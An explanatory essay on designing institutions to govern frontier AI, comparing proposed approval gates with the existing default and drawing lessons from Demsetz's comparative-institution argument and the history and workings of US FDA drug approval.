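# Designing institutions to govern AI: why abstract proposals often fail to beat the default, and what existing regulatory regimes teach

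## What it means for a design to beat the default

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and official decisions that shape how people build and release artificial intelligence. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Plans for governing them tend to require the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. A public body reviews the safety case and then approves it, asks for amendments or refuses. The plan contains a gate if there is a point in development or release that the developer may not pass without this approval.

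Institutional design is the choice of the bodies, powers, procedures, evidence and incentives through which a society makes and enforces decisions about AI. Without a new design, courts would still hear lawsuits, companies would still test their own models, and officials would still use their existing powers when something alarmed them. This mixture is the default, and a new design is worth having only if it does better. Institutional design is easy to do badly because a proposal, such as an agency with approval powers, can look like an improvement when it is compared with no governance at all.

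### A call for research, and a doubt about it

In a discussion forum post, *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, Scher (2023) pointed out that most governance plans for very powerful AI depend on a governing body reviewing the alignment plan of the team building the system. The body approves the plan, requests revisions or denies it, but nobody had worked out how it should reach that decision.

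Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. An alignment plan is a developer's account of how it will keep a system aligned through a particular step. Scher's examples of such steps are deploying a newly trained model, handing research over to AI systems, and training a bigger model. A reviewer can test a finished model but has only a forecast to judge when a training run has not begun. People who worked on alignment plans in 2023 also considered them weak. The speaker in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023) thought that plans of the kind described in the talk were probably not robust enough to meet the safety standards that a fellow researcher, Beth Barnes, wanted developers to follow. A body that applied such standards strictly would have refused every plan it reviewed, which would have amounted to a ban.

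Scher listed the procedural questions a designer would have to answer. How public should the review be, and should it invite open comment? If it does, who assesses the comments, and how do they factor into the decision? How should the body handle experts who disagree about whether a plan is safe, and what would the back-and-forth look like? Who makes the final decision, and who holds that group accountable? How should the body handle conflicts of interest, given that many of the relevant experts work at the companies under review? The answers constrain one another. Keeping company employees off the panel removes a conflict of interest but also much of the expertise. Publishing the safety case lets outsiders find its flaws but may also teach them how to misuse the model.

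Scher considered existing risk assessments and public consultations insufficient, and thought most were either easy to game or failed to collect most of the relevant information. Scher's post gives no worked example of this, and Scher describes its review of the subject as shallow. Scher also raises the main objection to the proposal, which is that the work might be intractable, too novel or too abstract, and that interested people might do better to make marginal improvements to current AI regulation.

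In the LessWrong comments on *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, a reader said that just about anyone could whip up a structure that takes a couple of stakeholders into account, and asked what a design would have to contain to make a difference. The respondent answered that it must be better than whatever officials would put in place by default, and that it must also get adopted. Achieving both probably takes a great deal of knowledge about regimes that already do this kind of work, such as drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), construction permitting and export licensing. The respondent expected most designs made without that knowledge to be useless, and admitted to having no particularly good ideas for improving on the default. The respondent compared the task to outdoing the whole risk-assessment industry on one dimension, but added that the industry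 has weak incentives to improve, which might leave room for an outsider.

On adoption, Dickens similarly concluded in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a later review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations, that policy research lowers risk only when governments act on it, and that too few people work on putting ideas into practice. The two barriers also interact, because whatever a designer concedes to get a plan through a legislature may be the part that made it better than the default.

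### What the default consists of

US regulators have a formal version of this comparison. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies to measure a proposed rule against a baseline. Both the 2003 text and a revision proposed in 2023 encourage a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The forecast should allow for changes in the market, changes in other regulations and how far firms comply with existing rules. Using a snapshot of today's practice instead would make a proposal look too good if companies are becoming more careful, and not good enough if they are becoming less careful. The budget office rescinded the revised circular in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, so the advice to use a no-action baseline still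 stands. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines* adds that an agency should back its baseline with its own data or with published research.

For frontier models the forecast has to cover at least four things, and they behave differently.

Existing law and the courts operate even if no one writes rules for AI. People can sue the maker of a product that injures them, and public authorities can act against deception. Most of this happens after the harm, so it prevents harm only to the extent that developers fear the legal consequences. That fear is weak when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay, or when no one could trace it to a particular model.

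Voluntary company practice comes earlier, at release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. Such restraint can be quick and well informed, because the developer knows the model best. But it lasts only as long as the company wishes, and it does not bind competitors.

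Officials can also put old agency powers to a new use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to demand a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this reading of the department's jurisdiction novel. A power reused this way has legal force immediately, but it keeps the categories that legislators wrote for the original problem.

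The last component is the hurried response to a crisis. The June 2026 order was also an example of this, since it followed what Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes as a frenzied process inside the administration. Hurry and borrowed powers need not go together, since an agency can stretch an old statute slowly and after consultation, and a frightened legislature can pass a new one in a week. Hurry deprives affected people of the chance to object before the decision. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes how each enforcement decision then becomes a precedent and the precedents start to work like a rule, so that a framework exists before anyone has deliberately defined one.

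So "AI is unregulated" is a poor baseline even in a country with no AI statute. Adding a new design can also change the four components. A company that must satisfy an agency may cut back its own testing, and a court may go easier on a developer whose model had official approval. A designer therefore has to compare the whole arrangement with the gate to the whole arrangement without it.

### Demsetz's argument

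The economist Harold Demsetz made the general case for comparisons of this kind in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government, or some other agency not subject to profit and loss, would have to finance research. Demsetz objected to this inference because Arrow had examined the market, found it short of the ideal, and given the job to an agency he had barely examined. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

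Demsetz called this way of reasoning the nirvana approach and contrasted it with a "comparative institution approach", in which the analyst chooses between real arrangements, all of them flawed. In the passage reproduced in *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz still allows the analyst to use the ideal as a standard, provided that the analyst compares every practical alternative with it and picks the one likely to come closest.

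Ignoring this advice leads to three fallacies that can easily appear in plans for AI. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is the inference Arrow made. In AI, a writer commits it by listing the failures of voluntary testing and concluding that a public agency should do the testing, without asking how often the agency would fail.

The fallacy of the free lunch is the mistake of calling a safeguard inefficient because it is incomplete. Arrow had complained that markets lacked certain contracts for passing risk to others. Demsetz replied that such contracts cost something to create, and that their absence is no defect if the cost exceeds the benefit. Similarly, a mine is not inefficient because it leaves some iron ore in the ground that would cost too much to dig up. Screening AI models also takes reviewers, secure testing facilities and months of waiting, so even the best feasible arrangement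 might let some dangerous models through.

A plan commits the "people could be different" fallacy if it works only when people stop behaving as they do. Arrow listed risk aversion among the reasons for underinvestment, and Demsetz replied that government employees are also risk-averse, especially about political risk. An AI gate would commit the same fallacy if it relied on officials who do not mind blame and developers who volunteer damaging results.

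Demsetz's argument applies to critics of regulation as well as critics of markets, though he is often read as a defender of markets and the Fraser Institute presents him that way. Someone who rejects a gate because regulators are slow, and who compares them with an imagined industry of careful developers, makes the same mistake as someone who compares real markets with an imagined ideal regulator.

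Near the end of the 1969 article, in a passage that *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes, Demsetz was fairly confident about the effects of abolishing a legal monopoly, because market competition would replace it and competition behaves fairly predictably. People who wanted government bodies to replace markets could not yet predict how those bodies would behave. This difficulty is the best reason to study drug approval or export licensing before designing an AI regulator, since their records are the closest thing available to evidence of how such a body acts once it exists.

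Oliver Williamson later turned the argument into a test, which he called remediableness. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and implement it with expected net gains, counting the cost of the transition. The test includes both of the forum's barriers. The presumption can fail if the obstacles to the better alternative are unfair, such as predatory conduct by incumbents. It also seems weaker for AI than for older fields. An arrangement that has outlasted rivals for decades has some claim to the benefit of the doubt, but an order that officials improvised in June 2026 has not had time to build such a record.

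Demsetz's own work had this problem too. In 1968 he proposed franchise bidding for natural monopolies, under which companies compete for the right to be the sole supplier, and Richard Posner applied the idea to cable television in 1972. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, note that both men left out the details of how to run the bidding. They also overlooked that the winner cannot move its investments to another use. Many firms may bid for the first contract, but once the winner has built its network, the buyer depends on that one supplier, even when the contract comes up for renewal.

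### An invented example

Suppose developers build 100 models and 5 of them are dangerous. All the numbers here are made up. Under the default, the developers' own tests flag 3 of the 5. The developers hold back 2 of those but release the third anyway, along with the 2 that the tests missed, so 3 dangerous models reach the public. The table compares this with three versions of a mandatory gate.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released |
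|---|---|---|
| Default: voluntary tests, developers decide | 2 | 3 |
| Gate with the same test, all models submitted | 3 | 2 |
| Gate with a test that catches 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Gate with the old test, 2 dangerous models never submitted or tested | 1.8 on average | 3.2 on average |

The gate with the old test stops one more dangerous model than the default does, only because developers can no longer ignore a warning. A better test stops one more. In the last row, the gate applies the old test, which catches 60% of dangerous models, to only 3 of the 5. On average it stops 1.8 of those and lets 1.2 through. Adding the 2 it never tests leaves 3.2 dangerous models in circulation, slightly more than under the default, even though the country now has an agency and a statute.

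The general condition is short. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous models that developers submit, $c$ the share of those that the gate's test catches, $c_0$ the share that voluntary tests would have caught, and $h$ the share of those warnings on which developers would have acted. The gate releases fewer dangerous models than the default when

$$s \cdot c > c_0 \cdot h.$$

In the example, $c_0 \cdot h$ is 0.6 times two thirds, or 0.4. With the old test, the gate therefore beats the default only if developers submit more than two thirds of the dangerous models, while with the 80% test they need to submit more than half. If the test stays the same, the gate beats the default only if developers comply with it more reliably than they used to heed their own warnings.

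The last row assumes that the 2 missing models escape all testing, and that assumption deserves scrutiny. If their developers kept testing and holding back models as they did under the default, about 1.2 of the 2 would reach the public, bringing the total to 2.4, and the gate would still beat the default. The gate does worse only if it drives out voluntary care, for example because developers stop running tests whose results they might have to hand over. That could happen, but whether it does depends on the particular regime. The example also counts all dangerous models as equal, although the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid the gate.

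The comparison so far has assumed that the gate has no downside, which is the free-lunch fallacy again. Suppose that review takes a month and that the agency refuses 10 of the 95 harmless models, all of which the developers would have released. With the 80% test, the gate prevents two dangerous releases. For each one prevented, harmless models are delayed by a combined 47.5 months and five harmless products never reach users. With the old test and full submission, the gate prevents only one dangerous release, so both figures double. These losses are well worth accepting if a dangerous release would be a catastrophe, but absurd if it would be a nuisance that the developer could patch the following week.

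It is easier to measure how long a real delay lasts than how much harm it does. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on the two Anthropic models on June 30, 2026, 18 days after imposing them (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The company had objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this objection, but the general worry is sound, because a standard that every model fails blocks all 95 harmless ones.

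### Five questions for every regime

The share of models that developers submit and the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch depend on an institution's procedures, so a designer cannot set them directly. For each existing regime, the answers to five questions about procedure largely explain both shares.

1. Who submits what? The answer fixes the regulated unit, the thing to which a permission attaches, such as a molecule, a building, a shipment or a version of a model. It also determines how easily a developer can stay outside the gate.
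2. Who judges the submission, and on what information? A reviewer who sees only the applicant's own tests will rarely catch more than the applicant did. Much depends here on regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and access to information that the regulator needs for its task.
3. How do the parties settle disagreement, both between applicant and regulator and among the experts whom the regulator consults?
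4. What follows a refusal or a missed deadline? A review clock sets the time limit for a decision together with the rule for what happens when it runs out. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency lets models through; if it counts as refusal, the same agency holds everything up.
5. Who checks the judges? Courts, legislatures and auditors can all do it, and each of them needs some way to find out that a decision was wrong. A harmful approval tends to become public sooner or later, whereas the cost of a mistaken refusal falls on people who may never learn what they went without.

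## How drug approval works in the United States

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective for a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many regulators can demand tests or block a product, but the FDA has long done both, which is why people often cite it as a model for AI.

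### From the laboratory to the application

The regulated unit is a molecule together with the use on its label. A firm that sells a drug for breast cancer needs new evidence before it may market the same drug for prostate cancer. Doctors may still prescribe it for prostate cancer, so approval controls what firms claim more tightly than what patients take. Few medicines avoid the approval process entirely, partly because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, insurers help enforce it by paying only for recognised products. The share $s$ that firms submit, in the earlier inequality, is therefore close to one.

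After animal tests, the firm (the "sponsor") asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people by submitting its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. It then waits 30 days. At this stage, the trial may start unless the FDA objects within that time. The FDA can also stop a trial later with an order called a clinical hold.

Trials usually run in three phases. Phase I tests the drug for toxicity, typically in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests it in patients, often a few hundred of them, to find a dose and some sign of benefit. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. As the AI Now Institute describes, the FDA and the firm agree beforehand on the end points, the outcomes that will count as success. Survival is one possible end point. A surrogate end point, such as tumour size, stands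 in for an outcome that would take longer to observe.

Much of the FDA's work therefore comes before a sponsor applies for approval. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency received about 5,200 meeting requests, 133 trial plans for formal assessment, and 157 original applications, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. The FDA and the sponsor have usually been arguing about the evidence for years by the time an application arrives.

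The application contains the trial data, a description of the drug's chemistry and manufacturing process, and a proposed label. A sponsor submitting new clinical data normally pays a fee of more than $4 million.

### Inside the review

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it is, a team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists examines it, while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The FDA does not repeat the trials, but it normally gets the data on individual patients, and its statisticians rerun the firm's analyses and try others. Reviewers can therefore draw their own conclusions from the firm's experiments, which is the main reason they can catch problems that the firm missed or preferred to ignore.

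Reviewers from each discipline write their own assessments, and a senior official decides whether to approve the drug. Any dissent stays in the file, and the FDA publishes much of that file when it approves a drug. For hard cases, the agency can call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA in public and then hold a nonbinding vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later decisions and found that the FDA disagreed with the committee in 22% of cases. In three quarters of those, the FDA was stricter.

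The FDA has ten months from the end of the 60-day filing period to review a new molecule, or six for a priority drug, one that promises a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. The agency commits to meeting that deadline 90% of the time. Missing it has no legal effect on the drug, which remains unapproved. The agency is under pressure to meet its deadlines because Congress must renew companies' user fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates those deadlines with the industry before each renewal. In 2025 the fees paid for about 93% of the staff time that the Office of New Drugs spent on the programme, according to staffing figures in the FDA report. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says the money buys timely reviews and more reviewers, but not approval.

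When the FDA refuses an application, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The sponsor can give up or fix them and resubmit, which starts a new review period of two or six months. In the first round of review, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal year 2024, by its own preliminary count. Many of the rest will probably be approved later, so the letter is closer to a request for corrections than a final rejection.

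A sponsor that thinks the reviewers are wrong can appeal to their superiors, who aim to answer within 30 days. The FDA recorded only seven appeals due for an answer in fiscal year 2025. The sponsor can then seek a formal hearing or go to federal court, but firms rarely do either. Judges tend to defer to the agency on science, and a company with more drugs coming is reluctant to sue the people who will review them.

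### After approval

After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further trials, change the label, collect reports of side effects and take the drug off the market. But its bargaining power drops once the drug is on sale. According to the AI Now Institute, that power peaks just before market entry, when the firm most wants the approval that only the agency can give.

Moore and Furberg (2014) followed the 20 therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to further study. Five years later the companies had met 26 of them, or 31%, and had submitted results for another eight. Some of the remaining studies were long and not due until later, but doctors had still prescribed these drugs for five years without most of the evidence that the FDA had asked for. The problem is worse for drugs approved through expedited review. The eight in this group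 had been tested on a median of 104 patients in the main efficacy trials, compared with 580 for the others.

Several bodies check the FDA, but none does so routinely. Congress holds hearings and controls the budget, an inspector general can investigate, and courts can overturn a decision that breaks the law. Public and private insurers judge drugs for themselves when they decide what to pay for. European regulators also review many of the same drugs, which gives outsiders a second opinion on much the same evidence. Few other approval systems provide this.

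### What the veto does to firms beforehand

The approval requirement has most of its effect on drugs that the FDA never refuses. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would need to satisfy itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. They also note that the system's main cost is these experiments, not the months of review.

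The FDA's veto affects which trials firms run and which drugs they drop, and a count of refusals measures neither effect. Suppose approval of a drug is worth $1 billion. A $100 million trial then pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by more than ten percentage points. Without the veto, the firm would run that trial only if doctors or insurers insisted on the result. Firms also have reason to drop weak candidates early, because a $100 million trial that is unlikely to persuade anyone isn't worth running.

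Future applications strengthen the pull. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because patents expire, so even a rich firm needs the FDA's cooperation again soon. Let $G$ be what a firm would gain by hiding a bad result, $q$ the chance that the agency finds out, $n$ the number of other drugs it has in development, $V$ the value of each approval, and $d$ the amount by which lost trust lowers each drug's chance. Leaving fines aside, honesty pays when

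$$q \cdot n \cdot d \cdot V > G.$$

If a firm has ten other drugs worth $500 million each, and being caught hiding a result lowers trust in the firm by five points, it loses $250 million. Hiding a result worth $200 million then loses money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds 80%. Because that threshold is high, reputation alone will not keep every firm honest, and inspections and fines still matter. A start-up with a single molecule has no other drugs to lose value, so it lacks this incentive to be honest.

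Officials could also use this dependence to punish companies. In BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*, Linda Marbán, the chief executive of Capricor Therapeutics, complains that the FDA "took a dislike" to the company's muscular dystrophy treatment under a former official and stayed negative after that official left. Marbán is hardly neutral, and she was speaking the day after a second rejection. Still, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a rejection reflects a grudge or a high standard.

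### How the powers accumulated

Congress built this system in pieces, usually after a scandal, and the scandal did not always match the remedy.

The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act followed exposés of filthy meatpacking plants and of patent medicines laced with alcohol and opiates. It banned adulterated and mislabelled products and required labels to disclose certain dangerous ingredients. Drugs did not need approval before sale, so the government had to find a bad product on the market and then prove its case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by holding that it did not cover false claims that a medicine could cure a disease.

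In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors could seize the stock only for mislabelling, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. The following year Congress required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend, the firm could sell the drug by default.

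The FDA's 60-day review deadline shaped the thalidomide case. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. While she was holding up the application, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. American patients had taken it too, because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors as "investigational" supplies, which the law barely regulated.

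The 1962 amendments required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug, whereas before its silence had counted as approval. They also gave the agency control over human trials and required firms to prove that a drug works, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and worthless remedies since 1959, and public alarm over thalidomide got a stalled bill passed. When the agency applied the new standard to about 3,400 products it had cleared since 1938, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective, even though the market had not removed them.

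### The cost of waiting and the cost of hurrying

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the earlier relationship between market size and drug launches to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. New drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, and Peltzman attributed essentially all of the drop to the law. But the decline had begun before 1962, and a count of launches gives a useless drug the same weight as a valuable one. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) improved on this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not copied the American rules. Over the 1960s, new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation explains a good part of the American decline, but that something else was also making new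 drugs harder to find.

Estimates of lives lost and saved are less certain. Gieringer (1985) estimated that American delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, while stricter screening than in other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The sixfold range in deaths reflects how much the estimate depends on assumptions about a few important drugs, and the estimate of benefits omits the value of knowing which treatments work.

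User fees offer a cleaner test because they sped up reviews without changing the formal standard. When Congress introduced them in 1992, reviews averaged more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median time to approval is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, is comparing an average with medians, which exaggerates the change if a few slow reviews pulled the average up, but the fall was clearly large. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access under the fee programme saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 life years. The fees therefore probably did more good than harm, though the estimated benefit is an economic gain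 converted into life years, not a count of survivors.

The deadline may do some harm that the fees do not. Median approval times for new molecules now equal the 60-day filing period plus six or ten months, so a typical approval comes around its due date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later, including about five times the odds of withdrawal. FDA staff disputed the data and the researchers corrected some of it, but a larger analysis in 2012 found the same pattern. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a serious safety event after approval, and the rate was 1.9 times as high among those approved close to the deadline. These findings don't prove that the deadline caused the harm, since difficult drugs take longer to review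 and may simply be riskier. Still, a designer who sets a hard deadline should expect many decisions to come just before it.

The FDA can also speed up access to drugs by approving them early. Since 1992 it has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate end point that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit, on condition that the firm confirms the benefit later. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) checked 93 cancer approvals of this kind. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them. For 39 others, the confirmatory result was on the same surrogate or a different one. A 2026 study covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* found that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, also based on surrogates. Those approvals do not carry the same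 built-in duty to confirm the benefit.

### Aducanumab

The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, strained nearly every part of this process. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. It was unclear whether clearing amyloid helps patients.

Biogen ran two phase III trials of the same design, each with more than 1,600 patients. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later data showed that in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose showed no benefit in the other trial. Biogen argued that too few patients in the failed trial had received the full dose for long enough, and applied for approval.

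The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but its statistician did not, because picking the better of two conflicting trials after the fact is a common way to reach a false conclusion. In November 2020 the advisory committee considered whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

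Seven months later the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval anyway, because the drug reduced amyloid, which the agency now accepted as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit. Officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid that way, so the outside experts never voted on the basis for the approval. Three of them resigned. The drug was initially priced at $56,000 a year, and it caused brain swelling in about a third of patients on the high dose. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

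The checks came afterwards, from several institutions. European regulators refused the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered it only for patients in clinical trials, which nearly ended sales. In December 2022, congressional investigators reported that FDA staff and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". That same month, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024.

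A similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 patients reported in 2022, so the FDA's bet on amyloid was reasonable. But the committee had voted on the evidence for aducanumab, and a later result for another drug does not make up for its weaknesses. The agency's close contact with Biogen is also harder to judge than it looks. The FDA normally gets good trials out of firms by meeting with them often, but an agency that helps shape the case for a drug will find it harder to reject that case.

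### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has lost many staff since early 2025, which tests how far an approval system depends on them. The drug centre lost 18% of its employees in fiscal year 2025, falling from 6,044 to 4,951, and had 4,888 by the end of December, according to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*. The centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 16% in the same fiscal year. Grossman calculated that the remaining staff would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work, and thought that would take years if it was possible at all (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*).

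The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. BioSpace reports that by the end of September 2026 the drug centre had gained a net 10 employees, while the biologics centre had lost another 36. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that the shortage was still affecting drug companies in November.

The FDA still met most of its deadlines. It missed 11% of them in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the bank RBC summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). But *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the agency met nearly all its goals for novel products over the whole year. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counts 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, while novel approvals rose from 19 to 26. Grossman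 warns in the same article that approvals reflect work done many months earlier, so they are slow to show changes at the agency. Staff may also have kept up the closely watched numbers by doing less of the work that isn't measured, but the published figures cannot show whether they did.

The FDA did rely less on its advisory committees in 2025. It held seven meetings and went against the committee's vote in three, compared with 16% of the time in 2020–24, according to an analysis by the bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With only seven meetings, three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate were still 16%. The drop in meetings is stronger evidence. No committee considered a drug between July 2025 and April 30, 2026, when one voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for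 another (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*).

One official skeptical of advisory committees told reporters that the meetings are slow and costly, that companies groom the public speakers, and that some panellists have not done the reading, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* (2026). These criticisms may be true, but a committee also forces the agency to defend its reasoning before it decides, and the aducanumab case would have been much harder for outsiders to examine without one. The FDA did become more open in another way in 2025, when it began publishing its refusal letters, which it had long treated as confidential. Outsiders can now compare a company's account of a rejection with the agency's own.

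Turnover among the agency's leaders probably hurt more than missed deadlines. BioSpace reports that ten people led the two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026. In February 2026 the biologics chief, Vinay Prasad, personally signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's flu vaccine. The agency soon reversed that decision and approved the vaccine in August. It also approved a melanoma treatment from Replimune that it had rejected twice under Prasad. New leaders withdrew advice that their predecessors had given to firms working on rare diseases, and some of that advice then changed again. Such reversals undermine the incentive described above, because a company will spend $100 million on the trial the regulator asked for only if it expects the regulator to want the same thing when the results come in.

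Politics also affected individual decisions. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and a source told CBS News that others in the administration had forced him to approve flavoured e-cigarettes (*Controversial FDA official leaving drug center post in latest departure at agency*). Permanent heads took over the drug and biologics centres in September, but the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of the presidential term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

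Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the next scheduled changes to drug review, which the FDA and the industry have negotiated for 2028–32. The agency could extend a review deadline once while a firm fixes problems found in a factory inspection, and an outside body would study why so many first-round reviews end in refusal. If Congress does not pass the new law by September 30, 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees that pay for most of its drug reviewers.

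## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

In May 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should review AI systems before release. When Senator John Kennedy pressed for details, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. In written answers to the committee, Marcus (2023) gave the idea one line in a list of suggestions.

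People still compare AI approval to drug approval. A White House adviser ruled out formal licensing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), but in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The proposal, stated this briefly, leaves all five questions about procedure open. It doesn't even settle whether a developer would submit a model, a product built on the model, or every update to either.

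### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell asked what conditions an industry must meet for approval regulation to work. They drew six conditions from drugs and medical devices and compared each with frontier AI in 2024. They took no position on whether drug approval is good policy.

A regulator has to be able to identify the product it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients. An AI model is much easier to change. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. Either change can make the model more dangerous, and Carpenter and Ezell found no clear rule for when the result counts as a new product. They also noted that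 a thief can run a model its developer never released, whereas a failed drug does no harm while it stays on the shelf. That is a reason to require approval before training as well as before release.

The definition has not settled since. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed meaning of "frontier AI". Some definitions compare a model's abilities with those of the best existing models, and others add a potential for severe harm. The paper also lists inference-time computation, the computing a model uses while working on an answer, among the sources of recent progress. This makes the product even harder to define, because the same model can do more for a user who pays for more computing. Drug labels handle a similar problem, that a drug's effects vary with the amount taken, by stating a dose.

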